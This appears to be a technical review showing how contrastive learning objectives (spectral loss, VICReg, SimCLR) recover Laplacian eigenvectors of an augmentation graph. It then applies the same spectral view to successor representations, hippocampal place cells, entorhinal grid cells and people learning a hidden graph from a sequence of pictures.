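Here $x$ and $x^+$ are two views of one photograph, and $x^-$ is a view of another photograph picked independently. The first term rewards similar vectors for related views, and the second penalises large dot products, positive or negative, between the vectors of unrelated views.

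This loss is a matrix factorisation in disguise. Let $\bar A = D^{-1/2}AD^{-1/2}$ be the normalised adjacency matrix, and suppose we want to approximate it by $FF^\top$, where $F$ has one row $F_x$ of $k$ numbers per view. The squared error is

$$\sum_{x,y}\left(\frac{A_{xy}}{\sqrt{d_x d_y}} - F_x\cdot F_y\right)^2 .$$

Now write each row as $F_x = \sqrt{d_x}\,f(x)$ and expand the square:

$$\sum_{x,y}\left(\frac{A_{xy}^2}{d_x d_y} \;-\; 2A_{xy}\,f(x)\cdot f(y) \;+\; d_x d_y\,\big(f(x)\cdot f(y)\big)^2\right).$$

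The first term doesn't depend on $f$. In the second, $A_{xy}$ is the probability that two views of one photograph are $x$ and $y$, so the sum is $-2\,\mathbb{E}[f(x)\cdot f(x^+)]$. In the third, $d_x d_y$ is the probability of getting $x$ and $y$ from two independent photographs, so the sum is the other term of the loss. Minimising the loss is therefore the same as finding the best approximation to $\bar A$.

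By a classical theorem, the best approximation in $k$ dimensions keeps the $k$ largest eigenvalues $\gamma_1 \ge \dots \ge \gamma_k$. Each column of $F$ is then an eigenvector of $\bar A$ multiplied by $\sqrt{\gamma_i}$, up to a rotation of the whole table. Because the program picks the two views of a photograph independently, no eigenvalue is negative, and the alternating patterns that complicated random walks on a ring are not a problem here.

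Dividing each row of $F$ by $\sqrt{d_x}$ recovers the network's output and turns the eigenvectors of $\bar A$ into eigenvectors of the random-walk matrix $P$. HaoChen and colleagues show that neither this division nor any invertible linear map of the vectors changes what a linear probe can predict, so the features are as good as the eigenvectors for linear probing.

The result also closely matches the hypothesis about principal components. The minimum is unique up to a rotation, which doesn't affect principal components. If each view is weighted by its probability, the principal components of the mean-centred features are exactly the eigenvectors of $P$ after the constant one, in order, with variances $\gamma_2, \gamma_3, \dots$. The spectral filter is a square root, as in the theory of word embeddings. This assumes that training reaches the global minimum and that the network can compute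 it. *Consistency of augmentation graph and network approximability in contrastive learning* (2025) examines the second assumption.

### A graph with four views

A small example has two photographs of cats, two of dogs, and four possible views, one for each photograph. Views $a$ and $b$ belong to the cats, and $c$ and $d$ to the dogs. Augmentation turns each photograph into its own view 60% of the time and into the other view of its class 30% of the time. It produces each view of the other class 5% of the time, perhaps because the crop shows only grass.

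If one view of a photograph is $a$, the chance that a second view of the same photograph is also $a$ is $0.6^2 + 0.3^2 + 0.05^2 + 0.05^2 = 0.455$. The same calculation gives a chance of 0.365 that the second view is $b$, and 0.09 each for $c$ and $d$. All four views are equally likely, so $\bar A$ and $P$ are the same matrix.

| Pattern on $a$, $b$, $c$, $d$ | Eigenvalue of $P$ | What it separates |
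|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1 | nothing |
| 1, 1, −1, −1 | 0.64 | cats from dogs |
| 1, −1, 0, 0 | 0.09 | one cat from the other |
| 0, 0, 1, −1 | 0.09 | one dog from the other |

With two dimensions, the loss is lowest when both cats are at $(1, 0.8)$ and both dogs at $(1, -0.8)$, up to a rotation. This minimum is −1.41, whereas the lowest loss possible when every view has the same vector is −1. Mean-centring removes the first coordinate, and the remaining axis separates the classes. With four dimensions, the network would also separate the two cats, but only by 0.85, compared with 1.6 between the classes along the class axis.

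### What a linear classifier can recover

The guarantee for linear probes depends on two properties of the graph. Let $\alpha$ be the lowest error rate any classifier could achieve when predicting a photograph's class from one of its views. A small $\alpha$ means few edges cross between classes. In the four-view graph, $\alpha$ is 0.1.

The other property is how hard it is to split the graph into many groups. Each division of the views into $j$ groups has a score, which is the largest share of any one group's edge weight that leads outside that group. The number $\rho_j$ is the lowest score among all such divisions. If the graph has $m$ tightly connected clusters, $\rho_m$ can be close to zero, but $\rho_{m+1}$ is larger because a division into $m+1$ groups has to split a cluster.

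HaoChen and colleagues prove that if there are $r$ classes and $k$ is at least $2r$, the error of the best linear probe is at most of order

$$\frac{\alpha}{\rho_{\lfloor k/2\rfloor}^2},$$

ignoring logarithmic factors. The network therefore needs more than about twice as many dimensions as the graph has clusters. A class may consist of several clusters, such as breeds of dog, provided that few edges lead to other classes.

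To prove this, suppose all $N$ views are equally likely, and give each view the value 1 if it looks like a cat and 0 if it looks like a dog. Few edges join views with different values, so the Dirichlet energy of this pattern, measured with $I - \bar A$, is at most $N\alpha$. The part of the pattern outside the $k$ smoothest eigenvectors contributes at least $\lambda_{k+1}$ times its squared length to this energy, where $\lambda_{k+1} = 1 - \gamma_{k+1}$. That part therefore has a mean squared size of at most $\alpha/\lambda_{k+1}$, and a linear probe can reproduce the rest. In the four-view graph with $k = 2$, the limit is $0.1/0.91 = 0.11$. The actual error is zero, because the class pattern is a sum of the first two eigenvectors.

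The loss also works in practice. The table gives the percentage of test images that a linear probe labelled correctly after 800 passes through the training data. CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet are collections of small photographs in 10, 100 and 200 classes, respectively. SimCLR and SimSiam are established methods that HaoChen and colleagues reran.

| | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Tiny-ImageNet |
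|---|---|---|---|
| SimCLR | 90.60 | 63.88 | 48.12 |
| SimSiam | 91.40 | 65.87 | 46.76 |
| Spectral contrastive loss | 92.07 | 66.18 | 49.86 |

After 100 training passes on the much larger ImageNet collection, the spectral loss scored 66.97%, between SimCLR's 66.5% and SimSiam's 68.1%. The small leads in the table don't establish that the spectral loss is better, because its figures are the best of three settings for the length of the vectors. On Tiny-ImageNet, scores across those settings ranged from 40.82% to 49.86%.

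The scores are also weak evidence about geometry. The probe takes its input from an earlier layer than the one whose output enters the loss, so the theorem doesn't directly cover the vectors that HaoChen and colleagues tested. They also couldn't compare those vectors with the true eigenvectors, because computing these would require listing all possible photographs.

### Other losses

Few practitioners use the spectral loss, so researchers later studied whether more common losses lead to the same eigenvectors. Balestriero and LeCun (2022) give the clearest answer, for VICReg, in *Contrastive and Non-Contrastive Self-Supervised Learning Recover Global and Local Spectral Embedding*. VICReg's loss has one term that pulls paired views together, one that keeps each coordinate's variance up, and one that keeps different coordinates uncorrelated. The first term is proportional to the Dirichlet energy.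 When the other two terms are held at exactly zero, minimising this energy gives a Laplacian eigenmap.

In normal use the terms trade off against one another. With a slightly altered variance term, and equal weights on variance and covariance, Balestriero and LeCun find an optimum in closed form. An eigenvector of $L$ with eigenvalue $\lambda$ gets a width proportional to

$$\sqrt{1 - c\lambda},$$

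where $c$ is the weight on pulling pairs together divided by the weight on the variance. A larger $c$ shrinks jagged patterns more. They connect SimCLR and another method, Barlow Twins, to different classical techniques, and recommend VICReg with a small $c$ when the pairs don't suit the task that the vectors will be used for.

The graph in these results contains only the training views, with edges between views of the same photograph. For 1,000 photographs with two views each, the graph is 1,000 separate pairs, so its zero-energy patterns distinguish views only by the photograph they came from. The equivalence with eigenmaps holds, but it doesn't predict which photographs will lie near each other.

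SimCLR's own loss, InfoNCE, is the subject of Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Contrastive Learning Is Spectral Clustering On Similarity Graph*. For a view with vector $z$ and its partner $z^+$, the loss is

$$-\log\frac{e^{z\cdot z^+/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{z\cdot z_j/\tau}},$$

where the sum runs over the partner and the other views, and $\tau$ is a constant. SimCLR gives every vector length 1, so $z\cdot z^+ = 1 - \tfrac12\|z - z^+\|^2$. Averaged over all pairs, the numerator therefore contributes the Dirichlet energy, apart from constants, and the denominator pushes views apart. Tan and colleagues prove that SimCLR minimises

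$$\operatorname{tr}(Z^\top L Z) + \log R(Z),$$

where the first term is the energy of the table of vectors $Z$ and the second is the repulsion. They extend the result to CLIP, which trains on images with captions, using a graph whose edges join images to texts.

Tan and colleagues call this spectral clustering, but their definition allows any second term. *UMAP Is Spectral Clustering on the Fuzzy Nearest-Neighbor Graph* (2026) notes that the solution consists of the lowest eigenvectors when there is no such term and the columns of $Z$ are orthonormal. SimCLR meets neither condition, and it requires all vectors to have the same length, which the eigenvectors can violate. They meet this requirement for a ring of weekdays, which they place on a circle, but they place a chain of weekdays on an arc where Monday lies 1.33 from the origin and Tuesday 0.81, and no stretching of the two axes makes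 all seven distances equal. So the theorem shows that SimCLR favors smooth patterns, but not that its final geometry matches the eigenvectors.

### When views of different images don't overlap

None of these results bear on classes unless the graph has edges between different photographs. Saunshi, Ash and colleagues (2022) argue in *Understanding Contrastive Learning Requires Incorporating Inductive Biases* that the augmented views used in practice may create hardly any such edges.

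In the four-view graph, if each photograph produces only its own view, $P$ is the identity matrix and every eigenvalue is 1. A network with two-dimensional embeddings can then reach a loss of −2 whether it groups the cats together and the dogs together or pairs each cat with a dog. With the second grouping, a linear probe can separate cats from dogs no better than chance. Even if each photograph produces the other view of its class one time in a thousand, the correct grouping's loss is only 0.008 lower.

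Saunshi and colleagues prove a general version. If views of different images never coincide and the network has few dimensions relative to the number of images, then for any set of vectors there is another with an equal or lower loss that is almost useless for predicting the labels. In that case, no guarantee based only on the graph and the loss value can be informative. HaoChen and colleagues' bound fails because it becomes 0/0, as *An Augmentation Overlap Theory of Contrastive Learning* (2025) points out.

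To measure the overlap, Saunshi and colleagues trained a network on the 5,000 training images of each CIFAR-10 class to identify which image a new view came from. Accuracy averaged more than 99.5% across the ten classes. If one class's 5,000 images were all that existed, another of their results would limit the first 129 eigenvalues of $I - \bar A$ to about 0.01 or less, so training a network with 128 dimensions would barely favor one smooth pattern over another.

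HaoChen and colleagues had already said that a graph of the training images alone would be nearly empty, and their theorem relies on chains of images outside the training set. High accuracy among 5,000 images doesn't rule out such chains, but it does show that the training data contain little direct evidence of them, so something else has to make up for the missing evidence.

Saunshi and colleagues' other experiments suggest that the network's architecture does this. They added a few pseudorandom pixels to each CIFAR-10 image, so that any view identified its image and the views of different images no longer overlapped. A ResNet, which applies the same small filters across the whole image, did not use the pixels and still learned good features. A vision transformer and an MLP-Mixer, which have fewer built-in assumptions about images, reached a much lower loss, but a linear probe on their features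 did little better than chance. With SimCLR's usual alterations and no added pixels, all three behaved similarly.

An artificial dataset allowed a comparison with the lowest possible loss. Each input is a list of +1s and −1s, and the label depends only on the first few entries. A view is a copy of an input with all the other entries shrunk by a common random factor. The shrinking preserves their signs, so the original can be recovered from any view.

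| Representation | Contrastive loss | Probe accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ideal, built by hand | 4.939 | 100% |
| Misleading, built by hand | 4.939 | 50% |
| Two-layer network | 5.039 | 74.1% |
| Two-layer network with weight decay | 5.040 | 89.5% |
| Linear map | 5.134 | 99.5% |

Weight decay is a penalty on large weights. Among the trained models, the linear map had the worst loss and the best features.

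### Patterns the network can compute

HaoChen and Ma (2022), in *A Theoretical Study of Inductive Biases in Contrastive Learning*, accept the objection and change the prediction. They keep the graph but consider only patterns the network can compute. The graph may have a huge number of separate clusters, but two of them count as one cluster if the network can't give them different values without also separating views that belong together.

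If four separate clusters sit at the corners of a square, the three ways of splitting them into two pairs correspond to Laplacian eigenvectors with the same eigenvalue. A linear map can separate left from right or top from bottom, but it can't give one value to two opposite corners and another value to the other two. A linear architecture therefore rules out the diagonal split, even though the graph alone does not.

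Their first theorem applies when the network can pick out each of $m$ clusters but can't split any of them cleanly. For clusters of equal size, the probe's error is at most about $\alpha/\beta$, where $\alpha$ is the chance that two views of one image fall in different clusters and $\beta$ measures how well connected each cluster is when tested only with patterns the network can compute. A second theorem uses eigenvectors instead of clusters and can require far fewer dimensions.

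In one version of the artificial dataset, each input has 20 entries, of which 3 are relevant. A linear map needs only 3 dimensions to learn a label that depends on one relevant entry. A network that can compute any function may reach the lowest loss and still fail to learn that label with any number of dimensions up to 524,288.

HaoChen and Ma also tested four architectures on CIFAR-10. They searched for $m$ uncorrelated patterns of equal spread that differ as little as possible between two views of an image. The score is the average squared difference, which is 0 if the views always agree and close to 2 if they are unrelated.

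| Number of patterns ($m$) | ResNet-18 | ResNet-101 | Wide ResNet | Vision transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.131 | 0.053 | 0.080 | 0.072 |
| 30 | 0.166 | 0.090 | 0.093 | 0.108 |
| 100 | 0.224 | 0.163 | 0.138 | 0.168 |
| 300 | 0.521 | 0.459 | 0.340 | 0.389 |

HaoChen and Ma read the rise as a sign that the networks can form about ten good clusters but not 300. The rise alone proves little, because the average of the $m$ smallest eigenvalues cannot fall as $m$ grows, whatever the architecture. The size of the scores in the last row is more informative, because if views of different images never overlapped and the network could compute any pattern, the score would stay at 0 until $m$ exceeded the number of images. Either the views overlap, or the architecture limits the patterns, or training failed to find the best ones, and the experiment doesn't distinguish these. HaoChen and Ma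 call the experiment a "crude surrogate" for testing whether clusters can be split.

More recent experiments support the general point. *The Loss Is Not Enough* (2026) studies when a network recovers, up to a rotation, the hidden variables that generated its data. When the training pairs failed a diversity condition, training with the contrastive loss didn't recover these variables, no matter how much data was available, unless the network's structure imposed further constraints.

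The revised theory still applies only under narrow conditions. The number of dimensions must equal the number of patterns the network can compute smoothly, because with spare dimensions the network may learn irrelevant patterns and omit useful ones. The theory also doesn't cover InfoNCE or account for the training algorithm. The training algorithm can matter, since on Saunshi and colleagues' artificial dataset, weight decay alone raised the two-layer network's accuracy by 15 points with almost no change in the loss.

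## Place cells, grid cells and the successor representation

A rat exploring a room moves from each place to an adjacent one, so its path is a walk on a graph, like the walks that DeepWalk treats as sentences. Neuroscientists have found two types of brain cell whose activity depends on where the rat is.

A place cell, in the hippocampus, fires when the rat is in one part of the room, while a grid cell, in the nearby medial entorhinal cortex, fires in many parts. A grid cell's firing locations form a hexagonal lattice across the floor, where every location has six nearest neighbours spaced 60° apart around it. Dorrell and Whittington (2026) review two decades of attempts to explain this pattern in *If Grid Cells are the Answer, What is the Question?*. They note that grid cells come in a handful of groups called modules. The cells in one module have lattices with the same spacing and orientation,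 shifted relative to one another so that together they cover the floor.

According to one theory, place cells store a prediction of where the animal will go, and grid cells are the eigenvectors of that prediction.

### The successor representation

Dayan introduced the successor representation in 1993 for programs that learn to predict reward. For each starting state, it gives the expected discounted number of visits to every state. The present moment counts as a full visit, and a visit $t$ steps ahead counts as $\gamma^t$, where the discount factor $\gamma$ is between 0 and 1.

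The probability of going from state $s$ to state $s'$ in $t$ steps is an entry of $P^t$, so the table of expected visits is

$$M = I + \gamma P + \gamma^2P^2 + \dots$$

Multiplying this series by $\gamma P$ moves every term one place along and gives $M - I$. Therefore $(I - \gamma P)M = I$, or

$$M = (I - \gamma P)^{-1}.$$

If $R(s')$ is the reward at $s'$, the expected total discounted reward starting from $s$ is $\sum_{s'} M(s,s')R(s')$. When the food in a maze moves, an animal that stores $M$ and $R$ separately only has to relearn $R$ to update its estimates. The new estimates still assume that the animal moves through the maze as it did before.

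The eigenvectors of $P$ are also eigenvectors of $M$. If $Pv = \lambda v$, then $(I - \gamma P)v = (1 - \gamma\lambda)v$. Multiplying both sides by $M$ gives $v = (1-\gamma\lambda)Mv$, and so

$$Mv = \frac{1}{1-\gamma\lambda}\,v .$$

This is the spectral filter of the successor representation. For a random walk on a ring of 12 nodes, it gives these weights:

| Waves round the ring | $\lambda$ | Weight, $\gamma = 0.5$ | Weight, $\gamma = 0.9$ |
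|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (constant) | 1 | 2.00 | 10.00 |
| 1 (pair) | 0.866 | 1.76 | 4.53 |
| 2 (pair) | 0.500 | 1.33 | 1.82 |
| 3 (pair) | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 4 (pair) | −0.500 | 0.80 | 0.69 |
| 5 (pair) | −0.866 | 0.70 | 0.56 |
| 6 (alternating) | −1 | 0.67 | 0.53 |

Smoother patterns always get larger weights in the successor representation, so the alternating pattern comes last, with a weight of 1 − 0.9 + 0.81 − … ≈ 0.53. In DeepWalk's five-step window, it ranked just ahead of the second pair before the logarithm.

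If each node's vector is its row of $M$, the hypothesis about principal components (PCs) holds exactly on the ring. The PCs are the waves, and the spread along each is proportional to its weight. The circle is 2.5 times as wide as the next circle when $\gamma$ is 0.9 and 1.3 times as wide when $\gamma$ is 0.5. On a graph with uneven degrees, $M$ isn't symmetric, so the PCs of its rows generally match the eigenvectors of $P$ only approximately.

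### Eigenvectors in reinforcement learning

Researchers in reinforcement learning, the study of how an agent can learn from reward, used Laplacian eigenvectors before anyone linked the successor representation to grid cells. In 2005 Mahadevan proposed them as building blocks for estimates of future reward and called them proto-value functions. Neighbouring states usually have similar expected future reward, so a few smooth eigenvectors can approximate the estimates for all states. *Temporal Abstraction in Reinforcement Learning with the Successor Representation* (2021) sets out the equivalence between proto-value functions and the eigenvectors of the successor representation.

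Machado and colleagues used the eigenvectors to generate goals in *A Laplacian Framework for Option Discovery in Reinforcement Learning* (2017). Their agent rewards itself for moving to states where a chosen eigenvector has a higher value. In two rooms joined by a door, the Fiedler vector is high in one room and low in the other, so an agent that seeks higher values learns to go through the door before it finds any outside reward.

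*Grid Cells as Spectral Successor Features* (2026) uses the filter to reduce what an agent has to learn. An agent often describes states by features and learns the total of each feature to expect in future. If the features are eigenvectors of $P$, each expected total is the feature's present value times a constant, so the agent doesn't have to learn the totals separately. $P$ must describe the agent's own movements, so its eigenvectors change when the agent's behaviour does.

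### Place cells as columns of M

Stachenfeld, Botvinick and Gershman (2017) proposed in *The hippocampus as a predictive map* that the hippocampus stores $M$. In their model, each place cell stands for one state $s'$, and its firing rate when the animal is at $s$ is proportional to $M(s,s')$. A map of where the cell fires is therefore a column of $M$.

For a random walk on the 12-node ring with $\gamma = 0.9$, a cell's column is 2.31 at its own node, 1.46 one step away, 0.93 two steps away and 0.28 on the opposite side. In an open room, the model predicts a round firing field that fades with distance, as most models of place cells do. To distinguish it from those models, a test therefore needs two places that are close together but that the animal rarely moves between.

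A wall creates such a case, because places on either side of it may be a few centimetres apart but many steps apart. A column of $M$ is therefore usually active on only one side. Recorded place fields also become distorted around barriers. When Alvernhe and colleagues used a barrier in a maze to force rats to take a detour, the fields near the barrier changed much more than distant ones, and the model reproduced this pattern.

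The successor representation depends on the direction of travel. A model based on the shortest path between two places would also account for walls, but not for direction. If the animal always goes clockwise round the 12-node ring, a cell's value is 1.39 at its own node, 1.25 one step before it and only 0.44 one step after it, because an animal that has just passed the node needs 11 more steps to return. The field therefore extends backwards from the node. Mehta and colleagues had found this skew in rats that ran repeatedly in one direction along a track.

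The model was less successful with rewards. Hollup and colleagues trained rats to swim round a ring-shaped pool to a hidden platform. More place fields were centred in the platform's segment than in any other, and the segment just before it had the second most. Stachenfeld and colleagues reproduced this pattern by assuming that the rat lingers at the platform. But their model gives larger fields near the platform, whereas the recorded fields were about the same size everywhere.

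In these simulations, the researcher decides how to divide the room into states. *Neurobiological successor features for spatial navigation* (de Cothi and Barry, 2020) avoids this choice by using inputs from boundary vector cells, which respond to walls at particular distances and directions. The model also accounts well for how place and grid cells change when experimenters stretch a room or insert a barrier.

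### Grid cells as eigenvectors

Stachenfeld and colleagues proposed that grid cells are a compressed form of $M$, with each cell corresponding to one eigenvector. They computed the eigenvectors for a random walk and replaced negative values with zero, since a cell can't fire at a negative rate. A brain that stored only the smooth eigenvectors could remove noise from a partly learned $M$. Unlike ordinary smoothing, this would not blur the predictions across walls.

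An eigenvector depends on the shape of the whole room, so the proposal can be tested. Stachenfeld and colleagues compared its predictions with three sets of recordings.

| Environment | Recorded grid cells | Eigenvectors |
|---|---|---|
| Square and circular rooms | Orientation follows the walls of a square and varies more in a circle | The same |
| Trapezoidal room | The pattern differs more between the two halves than in a square | The same |
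| Maze with parallel arms | The pattern often repeats in alternate arms | The same, with other patterns too |
| Two connected rooms | Identical patterns in both rooms at first, one joint pattern after several days | The same, if learning starts from separate one-room maps |

In the circular room the eigenvectors are degenerate, so no orientation is preferred. (Krupic and colleagues made the recordings in the square, circular and trapezoidal rooms, which is why they count as one set.)

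These comparisons are mostly qualitative, and researchers have some freedom in choosing which eigenvectors to compare with grid cells. Stachenfeld and colleagues found that many of the first 64 eigenvectors they computed resemble grid cells, while others are skewed or irregular. They suggest that the irregular ones correspond to other entorhinal cells, many of which don't fire in a regular grid.

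### Why a square room doesn't give hexagons

A square room is an open grid, so its eigenvectors are products of cosines. With sides of length 1 and many closely spaced places, they are

$$\cos(\pi a x)\cos(\pi b y), \qquad a, b = 0, 1, 2, \dots,$$

with Laplacian eigenvalues nearly proportional to $a^2 + b^2$. If $b$ is zero, the pattern is a set of stripes. If $a$ and $b$ are both 4, setting the negative values to zero leaves bumps in a checkerboard arrangement. Each bump in the middle of the room has four nearest neighbours at right angles, where a grid cell's would have six.

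A hexagonal pattern needs three waves of the same frequency whose directions are 60° apart. In the square room, adding twice the eigenvector with $a=4$ and $b=7$ to the one with $a=8$ and $b=0$ gives almost exactly this pattern. Their eigenvalues are in the ratio 65 to 64, so the mixture is nearly an eigenvector too. On an unbounded floor, all waves of one frequency have the same eigenvalue, so a hexagonal mixture is an exact eigenvector. *Prediction and Generalisation over Directed Actions by Grid Cells* (2020) relies on this to treat grid cells as eigenvectors.

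Hexagonal patterns are eigenvectors of the Laplacian, but so are stripes, squares and any other mixture of equally smooth waves, which means something else must select the hexagons.

### How non-negativity selects a hexagon

Dordek, Soudry and colleagues (2016), in *Extracting grid cell characteristics from place cell inputs*, found that a simple restriction on the connections between cells could do this. They simulated an animal wandering in a square box, with 625 place-like cells all connected to one output cell. Each connection strengthened when the two cells it joined were active together, under a rule that makes the connection strengths converge to the first principal component of the input.

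Dordek and colleagues joined opposite sides of the box, making it a wrapped grid. As expected for such a grid, the leading eigenvalues came in a group of four, and the output cell's firing pattern was square. They then prevented the connections from becoming negative, because most connections from the hippocampus to the entorhinal cortex are excitatory, and the firing pattern became hexagonal. The score for hexagonal structure, averaged across about 1,500 simulations, rose from 0.30 to 1.07.

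A simplified calculation shows why. We treat the connection strengths as a pattern across the floor, made only of waves at the frequency that the input favours. Any such pattern has negative values, so we add the smallest constant that removes them. If the input averages to zero, the constant contributes nothing to the output's variance. The best pattern is therefore the one in which the constant makes up the smallest share of the total squared size.

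| Pattern | Lowest value before the constant | Mean square of the waves | Share of squared size in the waves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stripes (one wave) | −1 | 0.5 | 33% |
| Squares (two waves at 90°) | −2 | 1 | 20% |
| Hexagons (three waves at 60°) | −1.5 | 1.5 | 40% |

For hexagons, the constant is 1.5 and its square is 2.25, and the waves contribute the other 1.5 of the total 3.75. The three waves can all peak at the same point, but their lowest points never coincide, so the pattern has tall peaks and shallow troughs. Two waves at right angles can reach their lowest points together, so squares need a larger constant. Sorscher and colleagues gave a related explanation, based on interactions among triplets of waves.

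Stachenfeld and colleagues discuss this result and accept that their account needs an additional constraint such as non-negativity. But non-negativity alone isn't enough to produce hexagons. Dordek and colleagues got none when they used plain bell-shaped place cells as input. They had to give the input an average of zero, for example by surrounding each place field with a ring of negative values or by using changes in the place cells' activity over time.

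Bell-shaped fields put the most weight on the slowest waves and steadily less on faster ones. Adding a negative ring moves the peak to an intermediate frequency, which sets the spacing of the hexagons, so the leading components are no longer the smoothest patterns. The successor representation's filter, $1/(1-\gamma\lambda)$, also falls steadily with frequency, so non-negativity alone would probably not turn the representation's columns into grid cells.

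### The dispute over trained networks

Sorscher and colleagues also trained recurrent neural networks to do path integration, which means tracking a simulated animal's position from its movements. These networks carry their activity from one step to the next. They had to report the position by reproducing the activity of target place cells, and they developed hexagonal cells when the targets had negative surrounds.

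According to Dorrell and Whittington, Schaeffer, Khona and Fiete objected in 2022 that the result depended on finely tuned parameters and on these target cells. Sorscher and colleagues replied, and two further rebuttals followed. Dorrell and Whittington find the tuning objection interesting but not decisive, since the brain could use the right parameters. They take the objection about target cells more seriously. Bell-shaped curves fit recorded place cells better than curves with a negative surround, and many of the more realistic targets produce no grid cells. If the hexagons depend on an intermediate frequency that the targets supply, training the network doesn't explain where that frequency comes from.

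Non-negative PCA also fails to produce a proper module, because its grids have two orientations 30° apart, whereas the grids in a real module share one orientation. The orientations agree only when the model also has to do path integration. Dorrell and Whittington explain that this helps because, if every grid in a module is a shifted copy of the others, a step north always moves activity from a given cell to the same next cell, wherever the animal is.

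A related problem is that the plain eigenvectors give the model only two cells per module, while real modules contain many. This is because, as on a ring, each wave is paired with a copy shifted by a quarter of a cycle, and every other shifted copy is a mixture of these two. Each grid cell is more plausibly a mixture of several eigenvectors than a single one.

### A torus in recorded activity

In an idealised grid cell, firing is a sum of three waves, $\cos\theta_1 + \cos\theta_2 + \cos\theta_3$, where each angle increases steadily as the animal moves in one of the three wave directions. Other cells in the same module have shifted copies of this lattice, and a shift replaces each cosine with a weighted sum of $\cos\theta_i$ and $\sin\theta_i$. Every cell's firing is therefore a combination of the same six patterns, so the activity of the whole module lies in a space of at most six dimensions,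 however many cells the module has.

The directions can be chosen so that the three angles always add up to zero, which leaves two free angles. As the animal moves around, the module's activity traces out a torus in six dimensions, with one independent way round it for each free angle. Moving by one lattice spacing returns the activity to where it started.

Gardner, Hermansen and colleagues (2022), in *Toroidal topology of population activity in grid cells*, found this torus in three rats. They recorded 7,671 cells and identified six modules, each with 65 to 149 grid cells suitable for the analysis in a square arena. In every module, the first six PCs explained an especially large part of the variation, as expected from the idealised module.

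To identify the shape, they placed a ball around each data point and let the balls grow until they merged. Holes in the merged shape that persist over a wide range of ball sizes are unlikely to be noise. A torus has one connected piece, two loops and one enclosed cavity. All six modules had these features, and they persisted longer than any feature in 1,000 shuffled versions of the data. The two loops met at 60°, as a hexagonal lattice requires.

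The grid-cell torus doesn't confirm the Laplacian's prediction for the graph of places. The rats' arena had walls, so its graph is an open grid, and the predicted shape is a flat sheet. The Laplacian does give a torus for a wrapped grid, but each place then has its own point on it. The grid-cell torus folds the floor over itself many times, so places one lattice spacing apart share a point, and the brain needs several modules with different spacings to tell them apart.

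### Attractor networks

The main rival explanation is that the torus comes from the connections between grid cells. In a continuous attractor network, these connections allow only certain patterns of activity to persist. One can picture the cells on a sheet whose opposite edges join, with one patch of them active. Signals about the animal's speed and direction push the patch across the sheet. Once it has crossed the whole sheet, the same cells fire again, so each cell's firing locations repeat across the floor. *Accurate path integration in continuous attractor network models of grid cells* (2008), by Burak and Fiete, showed that such a network can track position accurately and produce responses like those of grid cells.

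In this account too, the eigenvectors of the connection matrix are waves if the strength of the connection between two cells depends only on their distance on the wrapped sheet. This follows from the same theorem that Karkada and colleagues apply to words. But the graph here connects neurons, and the room has no effect on it.

When the environment changes, an eigenvector of the room should therefore change with it, while an attractor should keep the same cells active together. Gardner and colleagues also recorded the rats on a raised track shaped like a wagon wheel, which distorted the individual grids. The torus remained, and each cell stayed near its place on it, moving by an average of 31.5° between the arena and the track, compared with 135.8° when the cells were shuffled. The torus also appeared while the rats slept, in five of the six modules during REM sleep and in four during deep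 sleep. In one of the other two modules, it appeared in deep sleep when the researchers analysed only the cells that fire in bursts.

The contrast is even clearer in mice running on a wheel, because their environment is one-dimensional. The Laplacian eigenvectors of a line give an arc, but *Uncovering 2-D toroidal representations in grid cell ensemble activity during 1-D behavior* reports a two-dimensional torus. The torus persisted across sessions, even when its alignment with the virtual track on the animal's screen shifted.

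An attractor model is also consistent with the effects of room shape that supported the eigenvector account. Gardner and colleagues suggest that walls distort how positions on the floor map onto the torus but leave the torus itself unchanged. On this view, a distorted grid in a trapezoidal room is not evidence that the cells have computed the room's eigenvectors.

Attractor models also predict particular connections. Some entorhinal cells fire on a hexagonal lattice only when the animal faces a certain direction. In the models, these cells receive activity from an ordinary grid cell and pass it to another whose lattice is shifted in that direction. Dorrell and Whittington report that Vollan and colleagues estimated the connections from spike timing and found this arrangement.

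However, the torus in the data may reflect more than these connections. In *The role of oscillations in grid cells’ toroidal topology*, di Sarra, Jha and Roudi (2025) analysed recordings and a simple model and concluded that rhythmic activity plays a key part in the torus's appearance. A hexagonal firing map is also weak evidence about the wiring, because attractors with different shapes gave maps with similar spacing and hexagonal scores in the simulations of *Modeled grid cells aligned by a flexible attractor*.

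A system with hexagonal cells may not use them for path integration. Dorrell and Whittington describe trained networks that can still track position without their grid cells, because other cells with striped firing patterns track it. Chu and colleagues explained this in 2025 by showing that such networks split movement across the floor into two one-dimensional problems and solve each with a ring. The networks then build the hexagonal cells from the striped ones.

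Animals seem to depend on grid cells more. Gil and colleagues removed a type of receptor from part of the brain in mice, which disrupted grid cells but left other spatial cells intact, and the mice became worse at path integration. This supports the view that the brain uses grid cells to track position, but the experiment didn't test whether the brain also uses them to smooth predictions of future states.

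## People who learn a hidden graph from a sequence

Experiments with rats can't easily separate the graph of places from the space itself, because places one step apart are also close together. With people, researchers can leave space out. They draw a graph, assign a picture to each node at random, and show the pictures one at a time in the order of a walk on the graph. Participants never see the graph. They usually have another job to do, such as pressing a button that depends on the picture, and the researchers look for signs of the graph in their reaction times or brain activity. (Park and colleagues gave language models a similar task.)

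Random assignment means that pictures on neighbouring nodes look no more alike than any others, so only their order can teach anyone the graph.

### Three communities of five pictures

In *Neural representations of events arise from temporal community structure*, Schapiro, Rogers and colleagues (2013) studied why people experience a continuous stream of events as separate episodes. Most research had assumed that an episode ends when something surprising happens, so they used a graph on which every step is equally surprising.

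The graph has 15 nodes in three communities of five. Each community has three inner nodes, which connect to all the others in the community, and two border nodes. A border node connects to the three inner nodes in its community and to one border node in another community, but not to the other border node in its own community. Every node therefore has four neighbours, and a random walk moves to each with probability ¼, whether or not the step leads to another community.

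The communities still dominate the graph's eigenvectors. All degrees are equal, so $A$, $L$ and $P$ have the same eigenvectors. The two smoothest informative eigenvectors have an eigenvalue of 0.892 for $P$, and the next two have only 0.159. Plotting the smoothest two against each other puts the communities at the corners of an equilateral triangle. The three inner nodes of each community coincide. If we scale the plot so that these inner nodes are at distance 1 from the centre, the community's border nodes lie 0.31 from them, and connected border nodes from different communities are 1.14 apart.

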